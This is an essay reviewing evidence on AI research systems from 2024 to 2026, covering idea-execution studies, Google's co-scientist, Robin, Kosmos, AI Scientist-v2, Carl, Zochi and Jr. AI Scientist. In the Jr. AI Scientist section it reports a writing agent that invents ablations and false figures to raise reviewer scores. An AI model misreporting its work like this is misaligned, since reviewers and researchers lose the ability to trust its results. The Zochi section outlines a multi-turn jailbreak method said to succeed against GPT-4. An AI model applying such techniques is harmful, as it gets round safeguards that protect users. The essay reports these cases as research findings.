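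The average project scored below the threshold for conference acceptance, whether a person or a machine had the idea. On the reviewers' scale, an overall score of 3 was a clear rejection, 4 was "ok but not good enough", and 6 was just above the threshold. Several participants later turned their projects into paper submissions anyway.

### What a proposal hides

Most obviously, a proposal can't show whether its method works. Reviewers in the first study often scored ideas on the assumption that they would work. One wrote that a machine-generated idea for reducing bias would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that the outcome was very hard to predict. After the ideas were executed, reviewers could look at results. One gave a low score to "Empathetic Cascading Networks", another machine-generated idea, because it was not markedly better than prompting the model to be empathetic.

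Running the experiments also made existing faults easier to notice. Reviewers of the finished projects complained about missing comparisons with earlier methods, unsuitable metrics, heavy computing requirements and results that might not carry over to other settings. They had rarely mentioned these problems when they read the proposals. One reviewer wanted to know why a method had produced its results, which the paper did not discuss.

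Some of the machine proposals contained plans that nobody could carry out as written. One relied on a set of ethical dilemmas that did not exist. Another called for a study of how language varies between social groups, using two data sets that had no information about social groups. To save time and money, the participants replaced the planned human evaluators with automatic scoring in six of the 24 machine ideas and none of the human ones. One reviewer had been enthusiastic about one of these six ideas because it included an analysis by native speakers.

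These substitutions could have explained the whole result, since they removed one of the most attractive parts of the proposals. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without the six ideas, and the gap remained about the same size. Participants also made a similar number of changes to both groups of ideas, averaging 2.9 per human idea and 3.1 per machine idea.

Scores given before execution poorly predicted those given afterwards, even among the human ideas. For novelty, the correlation was close to zero in both groups. For excitement, it was −0.32 among the machine ideas, so the ideas that had most excited the first reviewers tended to score slightly lower after execution. These correlations are very uncertain, with only 24 projects in one group and 19 in the other, but they are a reason to distrust ratings of proposals, including the ratings that had put the machine ideas ahead.

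Of the three studies, the execution study comes closest to measuring whether an idea mattered, because reviewers judged excitement partly by the work's likely influence. It still could not test how well anyone frames a question. Both groups of ideas came from the same seven topics, and participants could not change the method, so they could not move to a different question after a disappointing result, as good researchers often do. If a prompting method failed but revealed an interesting fact about language models, participants could report that fact but could not rebuild the project around it.

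### Was implementation the bottleneck?

While the Stanford group was finding faults in the ideas, other researchers thought the ideas were good enough and the systems failed because they could not carry them out. Zhu, Xie and colleagues made the fullest case for this view in *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability*, dated 24 May 2025, shortly before the execution study came out. They cited the first Stanford study as evidence that language models could produce highly innovative ideas, and argued that the fundamental bottleneck was testing them.

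Their main evidence was that the models of the time did badly on a set of benchmarks. On PaperBench, where an agent reproduces machine-learning papers from scratch, the best score in their table was 26%. OpenAI's o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of the machine-learning competitions in MLE-Bench. On SciReplicate-Bench, where an agent writes code for algorithms described in NLP papers, the best agent produced working code for 39% of the tasks, even though it often seemed to understand the algorithm. The gap between writing code and getting results was especially wide on PaperBench, where one model earned 43.4% of the marks for writing the necessary code, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned only 1.8% of the marks for running the code successfully and 0.7% for matching the published results.

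Si and colleagues had the same problem in 2024 with an agent they built to carry out ideas automatically. Its code ran, but it often skipped or changed steps in the proposed method or the baseline, which made the results misleading. Together with the failed experiments in the audit of The AI Scientist, this shows that implementation was a serious weakness in 2024 and early 2025.

These benchmarks don't establish that poor execution was the main weakness. In all of them, a person has already chosen the problem, and usually the measure of success as well. A low score shows that an agent cannot do the assigned work, but not whether it would have chosen work worth doing. Finding out which weakness matters more requires holding one of them fixed. The execution study did this by having capable human researchers carry out both human and machine ideas. The machine ideas still lost their lead, which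 bad coding by an AI system cannot explain.

Zhu and colleagues also assessed 28 public papers by five AI scientist systems using DeepReviewer-14B, a language model that some of them had built to review papers. Each system's average rating was between 2.3 and 4.6 out of 10, where 6 was acceptable. The model flagged experimental weaknesses in all 28 papers, which Zhu and colleagues took as support for their position. But it also flagged concerns about novelty in 25 of them (89%), which counts against the view that ideas were the systems' strength. An LLM judge's complaints are weak evidence either way, and the developers may have published only their better papers.

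A better argument for the implementation view is that research questions improve through experiments. If a system's results are unreliable, they give it no good reason to drop a bad question or pursue a surprising finding. Zhu and colleagues point out that the systems lacked reliable feedback from experiments. If this argument is right, weak implementation would also lead systems to choose worse questions, and stronger coding agents should improve both the experiments and the questions.

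Zhu and colleagues mention an alternative in which the AI system supplies ideas and people carry them out. The execution study tested almost exactly this arrangement and found that AI ideas had no advantage over human ones, at least for prompting research with a 2024 model and no chance to revise the method.

Later agents made the narrow version of the diagnosis out of date. By July 2026, agents could do the engineering without help but lacked judgement about their research, according to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). A broader version is harder to separate from the problem of judgement, because Zhu and colleagues counted interpreting results as part of implementation. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, describes a system that tested its hypothesis even though its baseline, the standard method it was meant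 to improve on, performed 95% below established results. The code ran, but the comparison was meaningless, and a competent researcher would have stopped to find out what was wrong with the baseline.

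## 2025: multi-agent systems that start from a scientist's goal

Zhu and colleagues had mentioned an arrangement in which an AI system supplies the ideas and people carry them out. Google had already announced such a system, the AI co-scientist, in February 2025. A scientist writes a goal in ordinary language, and the system returns a ranked list of hypotheses with suggestions for testing them. People do the laboratory work. *Nature* published the developers' paper in May 2026, together with one on Robin, a system from the non-profit research organisation FutureHouse.

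Both are multi-agent systems, in which the scaffold gives separate jobs to several agents and passes text between them. All of the co-scientist's agents run on Google's Gemini 2.0, so they differ mainly in their prompts and tools.

### From a written goal to a ranked list

The goal can be a single question or a longer document with background and restrictions. Scientists can also add private papers, comment on the results and enter their own hypotheses, according to Levey in *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*. The scientist normally chooses the field, theme and question in advance, and the system starts at the hypothesis.

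*Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery* (Dolan, 2025) describes the main agents. A Generation agent searches the literature and writes the first hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists. A Reflection agent reviews them for quality, novelty and plausibility. A Ranking agent compares them in pairs, and an Evolution agent rewrites the best ones, for example by combining two of them. A Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms, and the scaffold adds this summary to the other agents' prompts in the next round, without changing the language model itself.

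The agents produce their first ideas within 15 minutes and continue reviewing and rewriting for hours or days, according to the *New Scientist* article *Can Google's new research assistant AI give scientists 'superpowers'?*. They can also query databases and use specialised programs such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

Unlike The AI Scientist, the co-scientist reads the literature before it proposes anything, and it uses criticism of one round of hypotheses to shape the next. But all the criticism comes from the same language model, and the system receives no new observations during a run unless a scientist enters a laboratory result.

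### How the tournament works

The Ranking agent uses Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Every hypothesis has a number, and the difference between two numbers gives the expected result of a match. If hypothesis A has rating R_A and hypothesis B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

After the match, A's new rating is R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating.

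Suppose A is new and starts at 1,200, B has risen to 1,400, and K is 32. The exponent is 200/400 = 0.5, so E_A is 1/(1 + 3.16), or about 0.24. The model reads both hypotheses, writes an argument about their merits and names A the winner. A gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and rises to 1,224, while B falls to 1,376. If A had lost, the more likely result, it would have dropped by only about 8 points, to 1,192.

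With a tournament, the system does not need to compare every pair of hypotheses, so it can use more of its computing time to rewrite the top-ranked ones. The tournament also avoids the nearly uniform scores that The AI Scientist gave its own ideas, because the model has to pick a winner in each comparison and cannot give every idea the same high score.

Still, an Elo rating only reflects how often the model preferred one hypothesis to others in the same pool. The best of a hundred bad hypotheses will have a high rating, and ratings for different research goals cannot be compared. Google reported that the top ratings rose the longer the system ran. This would happen to some extent even if the hypotheses stopped improving, because each new hypothesis enters with 1,200 points, and some of those points can pass to the top-rated hypotheses through later matches. The Evolution agent also rewrites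 hypotheses to do well with this particular judge. If Gemini tends to favour detailed mechanisms over vague ones, the tournament will select for detail, whether or not the mechanisms are real.

Google checked the ratings against GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. So the model's preferences track correctness to some extent, at least on questions whose answers experts already know. In a small comparison on 11 research goals, experts preferred the co-scientist's output to that of ordinary language models and gave it 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact. The experts were judging proposals, and such judgements had predicted little in the Stanford execution study, so laboratory tests are better evidence.

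### Drugs for leukaemia and liver fibrosis

Google's team asked for existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Experts selected which of the 30 candidates to take further. The team tested five on leukaemia cells in the laboratory, and three had some effect at concentrations that doctors could plausibly use in patients. The developers acknowledge that the drugs would still need rigorous preclinical and clinical testing, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the two *Nature* papers.

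It is hard to say what the three-out-of-five result should be compared with, because many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish, especially drugs that doctors already use against other cancers. Experts also chose which drugs from the system's list to test, so some of the credit may belong to them. To separate the experts' contribution from the system's, the team would have needed to test some of the candidates that the experts rejected, and some drugs that the experts had picked without seeing the list.

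The liver study did include a comparison with a person's choices. Gary Peltz, a professor at Stanford, wanted drugs for liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. In his prompt, he told the system to look at epigenomic mechanisms, chemical changes that alter gene activity without altering the DNA sequence. He also specified an experimental method using organoids, small clusters of human liver cells that his laboratory grows from stem cells. The co-scientist proposed three classes of protein as targets and suggested ways to measure the effects, some of which the team adopted.

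Drugs against two of the three classes reduced fibrosis in the organoids, while a drug against the third was too toxic. Peltz had also picked two targets with more support in the literature, and drugs against these did nothing. This result is encouraging, but five choices is a very small sample. If exactly two of the five were going to work, random picking would have put both among the co-scientist's three 30% of the time.

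The wider screen is a little more favourable to the system. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* (Guan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 drugs, and only five showed significant anti-fibrotic activity: the two from the co-scientist and three that researchers had already characterised. The other 20 are a control group only if somebody thought them equally promising beforehand.

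The most successful drug was vorinostat, an approved cancer treatment. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that it blocked 91% of "a damage response that can drive liver scarring". Specifically, Guan and colleagues found that it reduced the chromatin changes caused by TGFβ, a signalling protein involved in scarring, by 91%. These changes to the structure of DNA's packaging are a plausible step towards scar tissue, but the 91% figure doesn't measure scarring in a patient's liver.

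Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told *New Scientist* that the drugs were all well established as anti-fibrotic and that there was "nothing new here". Peltz searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and found more than 180,000 on liver fibrosis. Seven mentioned vorinostat, and by his count only two of those had investigated it as a treatment. Both men can be right, since someone had already proposed vorinostat for fibrosis but almost everyone had ignored it. Finding a neglected lead in a very large literature is useful, and arguably closer to choosing a good problem than inventing an unfamiliar method would have been. But Peltz had chosen the disease, and his prompt had narrowed the search to the kind of mechanism that vorinostat acts on.

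### The gene-transfer hypothesis

The co-scientist's best-known success came from a test that José Penadés and Tiago Dias da Costa set at Imperial College London. Any new hypothesis might take years to check, so they asked a question whose answer they had already found in the laboratory but not yet published.

It concerned phages, viruses that infect bacteria. A phage has a shell that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. Most phages infect only a narrow range of bacteria, because their tails fit only certain cells. Some pieces of bacterial DNA, called cf-PICIs, can make their own shells but not tails, so they depend on phages to spread. Yet biologists had found identical cf-PICIs in many bacterial species and wanted to know how they got there.

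The Imperial team had discovered that the tailless shells leave the cell and pick up tails from various phages, including some that infect other species. The co-scientist returned five hypotheses within two days, and the first was that cf-PICI shells can interact with a wide range of phage tails. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) adds that the team had held back its results because of a pending patent, so the system could not have read them.

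The dispute is about how much of the answer was in the material the team supplied. According to Horizons, the team supplied the research question, an introduction and a list of references. *New Scientist* found that the material included a paper the team had published in 2023, which reported that this family of elements "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". So the system did not have to come up with tail theft. It still had to get from the researchers' belief that the elements took tails within the same cell to the idea that they take tails from many different phages.

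*New Scientist* suggested that the system may have reached its hypothesis by overlooking the limitation that had held the researchers back. Dolan describes this more kindly, as freedom from the researchers' assumptions. It is hard to tell from a single success which description is right. A system that ignores real limitations as readily as imaginary ones would sometimes produce a brilliant hypothesis but often a wrong one. Checking whether this system does so would take many more questions with hidden answers.

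Penadés accepts that "everything was already published, but in different bits", but he credits the system with putting the bits together and says that it "suggests things that you never thought about". His team also gave the problem to other AI systems. None found the answer, and some failed even when they had the paper that described it. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) report this comparison in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* and add that some of the other four hypotheses opened new lines of research in their laboratories. Some of the paper's authors are Google employees, although Penadés told *New Scientist* that he had received no funding from the company.

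The strongest part of this reply is the failure of the other systems, because at least one of them should have found the answer if the prompt had given it away. The reply is weaker as evidence for the tournament, because once the right hypothesis was among the five, a random order would have put it first one time in five.

The material also gave away how to frame the problem, which received less attention in the dispute. The researchers knew the answer when they wrote the question, so they knew that the puzzle had a solution, that it lay in how these elements spread between species, and which papers a reader would need. Somebody working on the problem in earlier years would have known none of this and might have been asking a different question. The test is therefore a fair one of forming a hypothesis, but it cannot measure problem choice. Costa told Levey that scientists spend a considerable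 amount of time "identifying the right scientific questions to ask". He hoped that AI would direct researchers to the most important ones, but in his own experiment he and Penadés had chosen the question.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) goes further and claims that the insight would have saved the team years. It might well have saved them some dead ends, but the correct hypothesis was one of five, and they would still have needed experiments to show that shells without tails leave the cell, attach to foreign tails and carry DNA into another species.

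### Robin and a disease of the eye

Unlike the co-scientist in most of these tests, Robin also analyses the laboratory results and uses them to propose the next experiment. Two of its agents, Crow and Falcon, search the literature, and a third, Finch, analyses data. They ran on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

In the main demonstration, FutureHouse's researchers gave Robin the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin proposed mechanisms and ways to test them in cells, and an LLM judge ranked the proposals by comparing them in pairs. The top-ranked proposal concerned a layer of cells behind the retina that clears away debris from the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed looking for drugs that would make this layer clear more debris, then listed and ranked candidates.

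People carried out the experiments, and Finch analysed the measurements. One of the first drugs that worked blocks enzymes called ROCK. Robin then suggested measuring which genes the drug had switched on or off, and the results pointed to a possible new target. In a second round, Robin proposed ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan use for glaucoma. It worked better in the cells than the earlier drug. Nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration before, according to Nature Asia, but researchers had already studied other ROCK inhibitors in retinal cells.

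Olivier Elemento of Weill Cornell Medicine, quoted in Clinical Laboratory International, saw the two systems as a shift towards "a laboratory discovery cycle with AI involved in every step". In Robin's case, a result did change what the system investigated next, which had not happened in the original runs of The AI Scientist. But the change was limited because FutureHouse had written the sequence into the scaffold: find a mechanism, find a test, find a drug, analyse the data, and look for a better drug. Robin could investigate how its first drug worked, but it had no way to reject the mechanism it had started from and study something else. The evidence also comes only from cells in a dish. The whole project assumes that clearing more debris would slow patients' loss of sight, which Robin's experiments did not test.

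### Kosmos and the accuracy of its statements

Kosmos, which the FutureHouse spin-out Edison Scientific released in November 2025, starts from a scientist's data set as well as a goal. For up to 12 hours, it alternates between analysing the data and reading papers. It collects its findings in a shared record, which Edison calls a world model and which helps it choose its next tasks. An average run involves about 1,500 papers and 42,000 lines of code. Kosmos then produces a report in which every statement cites a paper or part of its own analysis.

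This made it possible to check the reports sentence by sentence. Edison had independent scientists assess 102 statements from three reports.

| Type of statement | Checked | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 55 | 47 | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 28 | 23 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 19 | 11 | 57.9% |
| All | 102 | 81 | 79.4% |

Interpretive statements, which explain what combined results mean, did much worse than data-analysis statements. With only nineteen interpretive statements, the true share could easily be 40% or 75%, but a difference this large would be unusual if the two types were equally reliable. It also fits The AI Scientist's dual-scale paper, where the numbers were sounder than the explanation.

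The interpretive statements matter most for framing questions because they determine what the system investigates next. An error in one calculation may affect only one sentence of the report, but if the system misinterprets a correct calculation and enters that interpretation in the shared record, it can spend many later steps on a question based on that mistake.

Accurate findings can also be unimportant. Edison acknowledged that Kosmos often goes "down rabbit holes" or pursues findings that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and said that its own staff often ran the system several times on the same goal. A large data set contains many correlations, and a system that can test thousands of them needs a way to judge which ones matter.

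The company presented seven findings from work with academic groups. Three reproduced results that the groups had already reached but that Kosmos had not read during its run, a design similar to the gene-transfer test. The company described the other four as new. The scientists who worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run did the equivalent of about six months of their own work. This estimate is their impression, and it excludes the work they had done to choose the problem and collect the data.

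### Who chose what

| Test | Disease or topic | Question | Candidates | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-scientist: leukaemia | Google's team | Google's team | System listed them, experts selected | People designed and ran it |
| Co-scientist: liver fibrosis | Peltz | Peltz, who also named the type of mechanism | System proposed three classes of target; Peltz added two targets | Peltz chose the organoids, system suggested measurements, people ran it |
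| Co-scientist: gene transfer | Penadés and Costa | Penadés and Costa | System proposed five hypotheses | The Imperial team had already done it |
| Robin: macular degeneration | FutureHouse | FutureHouse set the search for a drug, Robin chose the mechanism | Robin | Robin outlined it, people ran it |
| Kosmos | Outside scientists | Scientists set the goal, Kosmos chose narrower questions | Kosmos | Scientists had collected the data, Kosmos chose the analyses |

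The builders think this division of labour is right. According to Nature Asia, both teams stress that their systems are meant to work with researchers and that a scientist would always be involved. Peltz told Dolan that AI output is most valuable to experts in the area, because they can best assess it. He also thought that a scientist should usually go back and forth with the system to define the question better, although he had used a single prompt for the liver study.

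There is also an economic argument for this. In *Conjecture Machines*, Google DeepMind argues that agents have made hypotheses easy to produce, but testing them is still slow and expensive because cells grow no faster than before. The difficulty is then in knowing which ideas to pursue. Google DeepMind thinks agents are beginning to help with this, but it also says that a system tuned for caution drifts towards what is already known, while one tuned for originality is more likely to go wrong. If a laboratory can test only five hypotheses a year, it has good reason to let an experienced scientist choose them.

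Leaving the question to the scientist is a reasonable way to build a useful tool, but it limits what the co-scientist's successes can show. A good hypothesis is very valuable when a person has already picked an important disease, ruled out most of the possible mechanisms and has a working test ready. The same system might do much worse with a goal such as "find something important about the liver", and none of these tests used a goal that broad.

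Outside researchers have had difficulty checking the claims. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that Google's 2025 study was "more of a showcase paper" than a full account of the technical details. She added that the system needed so much computing power that scientists could not easily replicate the study without working with Google. In May 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it would offer the system to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation, which should make independent tests easier.

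The laboratory tests also lacked an important comparison with the older, specialised methods that researchers have used since the 2000s to find new uses for drugs. The gene-transfer case used other language models for comparison, and the liver case used Peltz's two choices. One of the older methods searches for drugs whose effect on gene activity is roughly the reverse of the disease's. Drugs like vorinostat, which alter the activity of many genes at once, tend to turn up in these searches, so a much simpler program might have suggested vorinostat too. A fair test would give both methods the same list of approved drugs, take an equal number of suggestions from each, and have a laboratory test them without knowing which method had suggested which.

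## Spring to autumn 2025: machine-written papers pass peer review

While Google and FutureHouse built systems that start from a scientist's goal, Sakana AI gave its system more freedom. The first AI Scientist needed a working program that people had written for each topic. AI Scientist-v2, released in April 2025, needs only a broad theme and chooses the question, metric and code itself.

The AI Scientist-v2 begins by writing a proposal. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) compare this step to drafting an abstract or a grant application before deciding how to implement anything. The proposal sets out a research problem, suggests a new method and predicts the outcome. It also includes a short hypothesis, which the first system's form did not include. The model can search Semantic Scholar while writing the proposal and revise its idea in response to what it finds. The first system used the search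 only to accept or reject a finished idea.

### A tree of experiments

The finished proposal goes through four stages of experiments. The first is meant to produce a minimal prototype that runs. The second tunes settings such as the learning rate until training is stable and the code works on at least two data sets. The main experiments come third and ablations fourth. These last two stages end when the computing budget runs out.

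Within each stage, the system grows a tree of programs. Each node holds a plan, a script and the results of running it. The system can add a repaired copy of a script that crashed or a modified copy of one that ran, and it tries several such copies at once. A language model chooses which working script to develop further, based on the scripts' scores, training curves and plots. A second model, which can read images, checks the plots and marks a node as faulty if, for example, a legend is missing. At the end of the stage, an LLM judge picks the best node as the starting point for the next one. The system also repeats selected experiments with different random seeds to see how much the results vary.

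The first AI Scientist made a single chain of edits, so one bad early decision could spoil everything after it. Tree search makes it easy to abandon a bad start. But every branch tests the same proposal, because the scaffold supplies the hypothesis, task and metrics before the search begins. A disappointing result can change the code but not the question. Choosing nodes partly by their scores also favours versions in which the proposed method seems to work, which are not always the best tests of the hypothesis.

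### Three papers among forty-three

Sakana AI tested the system on a workshop at ICLR 2025 called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which invited papers on the limitations of deep learning and on ideas that had failed. Yamada and colleagues put the theme from the workshop's website in the prompt. The system returned about twenty proposals, all on core topics in machine learning. The team then changed the prompt to ask for real-world applications in areas such as agriculture and public health, and received about twenty more.

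People picked three of these forty or so proposals for their fit with the theme and their potential interest. The system ran each one several times with different random seeds, and the team submitted the best manuscript for each proposal. Nobody edited the code, the results or the text.

The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45% of submissions, and the other two fell short of acceptance. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw any successful paper, because researchers had not yet settled whether such work belongs in the scientific record, so the organisers never made a final decision. They later told the team that they would very probably have accepted the paper, though Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist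 Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) acknowledged that they could in theory have rejected it.

The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. If each of the three papers had a 70% chance of acceptance, there was a 97% chance that at least one would get in. In Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*, Jodi Schneider of the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that a mediocre graduate student could do as well, but estimated that such a student might need a whole semester to write a first workshop paper. The system took at most 15 hours and about $140, according to Jeff Clune, one of its builders. Clune called the papers "okay but not great", and his team concluded that none of them met the main conference's standard.

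Critics also objected to the selection. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta, quoted in TechCrunch's *Sakana claims its AI-generated paper passed peer review*, called the result "a bit misleading" because people had picked the outputs they thought might get in. Yamada and colleagues replied in their 2026 account that without any filtering the system would have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. This is a good defense of the claim that the system wrote the papers, but people still chose the problems when they picked three proposals out of forty. The team itself likened this step to deciding which experiments to fund.

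### The question the successful paper asked

The successful paper was about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. For example, a network trained on some arithmetic expressions should be able to work out new ones that use the same operations. The experiments tested whether networks get better at this if training penalises large changes in their internal representation from one symbol to the next. On artificial arithmetic expressions, the penalty brought no significant improvement and sometimes made training worse.

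A new method that does not work is hard to publish at most venues. This workshop was looking for such results, and its reviewers praised the paper for presenting its failure clearly. Sakana AI defended the choice of venue by saying that the theme was broad and that science needs somewhere to publish negative findings. Both points are fair, but the choice also meant that the system avoided a test most papers on new methods face, because it could satisfy the theme without picking a promising method.

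All three reviewers wanted a better explanation of why penalizing large changes between symbols should help a network handle new combinations. Whether the penalty helped was a specific, answerable question, but a researcher who had no good reason to expect it to work would learn little from its failure.

The team inspected the paper itself and found faults that matter more than the missing explanation. About 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets, a serious problem in a study of how networks handle examples they have not seen. The paper's wording also suggested that the penalty applied to the network's hidden states, its running memory of the sequence, when it actually applied to the representations of the input symbols. In the two published reviews, one reviewer gave the paper a 7 but described the penalty incorrectly. The other gave it a 6 and reported a confidence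 level that means they quite likely missed central parts of the paper.

The paper also left out the proposed tests on machine translation and questions about geography, and included only the artificial arithmetic.

### Newer models, higher scores

Yamada and colleagues also ran the system with language models released at different times. Papers from newer models scored higher, and the correlation was statistically significant (p < 0.00001). On average, papers from recent models came close to the borderline for workshop acceptance. Scores also rose when the system could try more nodes in its tree search. Sakana AI called the improvement with newer models a "scaling law" and expected future versions to be much more capable.

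All these scores came from the builders' own Automated Reviewer, which agrees with conference decisions about as well as human reviewers agree with each other. It reads the manuscript but not the code, so clearer prose or an extra experiment can raise a score even if the question is no better. The runs behind both trends used only two image data sets, one of birds and one of celebrities' faces. The trends probably reflect how well the models carry out and write up a study more than how well they choose one.

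Raffel's *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era* (June 2026) offers some outside support for the trend. He wrote that coding agents could now "readily churn out workshop-quality papers". He had given an agent a few papers to start from and a general outline of the research process, and it produced a plausible submission after a few hours. But he called acceptance at reputable conferences "a debatable achievement".

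### Carl and Zochi

Two other start-ups announced similar successes in the same months. According to TechCrunch's *Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity* (2025), neither, unlike Sakana AI, had told the ICLR organisers beforehand that it was submitting machine-generated papers.

The Autoscience Institute's system, Carl, had three of four papers accepted at ICLR workshops, "with varying levels of human input", according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*. The company told Buntz (2025), in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically*, that Carl had done better than Sakana AI's system because it had a higher acceptance rate and its papers were accepted at ordinary workshops. But AI News' *Autoscience Carl* (2025) places the accepted papers in the Tiny Papers track. Sakana AI, evidently referring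 to Carl, pointed out that this track has lower requirements than most workshops and that the reviewers' average recommendation was to reject. It added that people had written the related-work sections, polished the language and corrected the citations.

A workshop later accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl. Autoscience reported that people made only minor edits to it. The paper describes a simple classifier that uses a language model's early internal signals to predict whether the model will refuse a request, and reports 93.1% accuracy. Autoscience credits Carl with forming its hypotheses, but Buntz's interview with the founder, Eliot Cowan, does not make clear who set the topics. Cowan said people were better at long-range planning, and Buntz writes that the company treats Carl like a junior colleague.

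Zochi, a system from the start-up Intology, passed a harder test in 2025, when one of the leading conferences on language processing, run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), accepted a Zochi paper for its main proceedings. The conference had accepted 21.3% of submissions the year before. Intology reports in *Zochi publishes a paper* that the senior reviewer gave the ACL paper a final score of 4, which put it in the top 8.2%.

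Intology gave Zochi the research domain "novel jailbreaking methods". Jailbreaking means getting a language model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. Zochi narrowed this to attacks spread over several turns of a conversation. Its method, Tempest, tries many versions of the conversation in parallel and builds on those in which the model has partly complied. According to Intology, Tempest succeeded against GPT-4 in 97% of cases and needed fewer queries than earlier methods. People made the figures, checked the code and results, and wrote the replies to reviewers.

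Zochi's paper is much better evidence of competent research than the workshop papers, but it has the same limitation as the Stanford study as evidence about framing questions. The goal of finding a new method was already part of the domain, and the field already measured success by the share of attacks that work. Multi-turn attacks were not a new direction either, since Intology compared Tempest with existing ones. Zochi found a better method for a problem that other researchers had already defined, as many human researchers at the conference also do.

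### A conference for AI authors

In October 2025, researchers at Stanford and Together AI held Agents4Science, an online conference that required every paper to have an AI system as its first author. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, by the organisers Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), reports that the conference received 253 complete submissions. Three language models reviewed them all, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

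The human co-authors had to estimate how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing. People had contributed more to the first two stages than to the last two. The co-authors credited AI with at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions, but in only 14.9% of accepted papers.

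Bianchi and colleagues took this drop as a sign that better papers involved more human work, but the numbers are small. Judging by the percentages, the conference accepted about 7 of 59 almost fully automated papers (12%) and about 40 of the other 194 (21%), and a gap of that size would arise by chance more than one time in ten. By the organisers' count, the wider group of papers in which AI had done more than half the work at each stage made up almost the same share of submissions (56.7%) as of accepted papers (55.3%). The co-authors' estimates are also hard to check, and the co-authors had a reason to exaggerate the AI's share because the conference was for AI authors.

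In their comments, some co-authors complained that the models lacked creativity, and one wrote that the AI had struggled to come up with experiments "beyond the templates it had been given". Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed some of the papers, told Science News (*A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, 2025) that they were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She doubted that current agents could design good scientific questions and warned that their technical skill could hide poor judgement.

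One of the conference's three top papers is a partial counterexample, because ChatGPT suggested its topic, but only after a person told it which problems mattered. Silvia Terragni, an engineer at the freelancing platform Upwork, described the kinds of problems her company deals with and asked for paper ideas. One of ChatGPT's suggestions became the paper, which simulates a job market with language models as the participants.

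### Do scores rise when people supply the problem?

A group at the University of Tokyo thought that systems like AI Scientist-v2 did poor work because they had no clear goal. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes their system, Jr. AI Scientist, which starts as a new student often does, by trying to improve on one published paper. Given the paper's source text and code, a language model lists its limitations and proposes an improvement. A coding agent then implements the proposal and modifies it until it beats the original method or reaches 50 rounds.

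The group started from three papers, two on recognising images that belong to none of a model's categories and one on detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data. Miyai and colleagues scored the results with DeepReviewer-14B, the reviewing model that Zhu and colleagues had used. The table compares these results with public papers from three other systems.

| System | What people supplied | Papers scored | Average rating (1–10) |
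|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Template code | 10 | 3.30 |
| AI-Researcher | 15 to 20 existing papers | 7 | 3.25 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | A general idea | 3 | 2.75 |
| Jr. AI Scientist | One paper and its code | 3 | 5.75 |

The system with the most specific starting point scored highest and the one with the least specific scored lowest, which fits the view that supplying the problem helps. But the systems also differed in other ways. Jr. AI Scientist used a newer and much better coding agent, Claude Code. It could reuse the original paper's references and consult its descriptions of earlier work, so its papers were likely to look more professional regardless of the research question. It also revised its drafts in response to comments from AI reviewers, which may have improved its scores from a program like DeepReviewer much more than it improved the research.

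For each starting point, a team member who knew the original paper well also chose the best of six manuscripts. The average score for all 18 manuscripts was 5.30, so selection explains only a small part of the lead. A cleaner test would run the same system with the same models twice, once with a starting paper and once with only a theme.

The scores are doubtful. When an AI reviewer flagged too few ablations, the writing agent often invented some, and the score went up. For one starting paper, the team passed over two manuscripts that had higher ratings than the one it chose but contained more false numbers and claims. DeepReviewer also scored all three AI Scientist-v2 papers at 3.25 or lower. These were probably the three workshop submissions. If so, DeepReviewer rated the successful one far below the 6.33 that human reviewers gave it.

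The starting paper largely determines the question, which is how to beat that paper's method on the same task. Repeated attempts can succeed by luck. If a useless change had a 5% chance of appearing to beat the original, 50 independent attempts would produce at least one false success 92% of the time. Miyai and colleagues accept that some of their gains may have been accidental.

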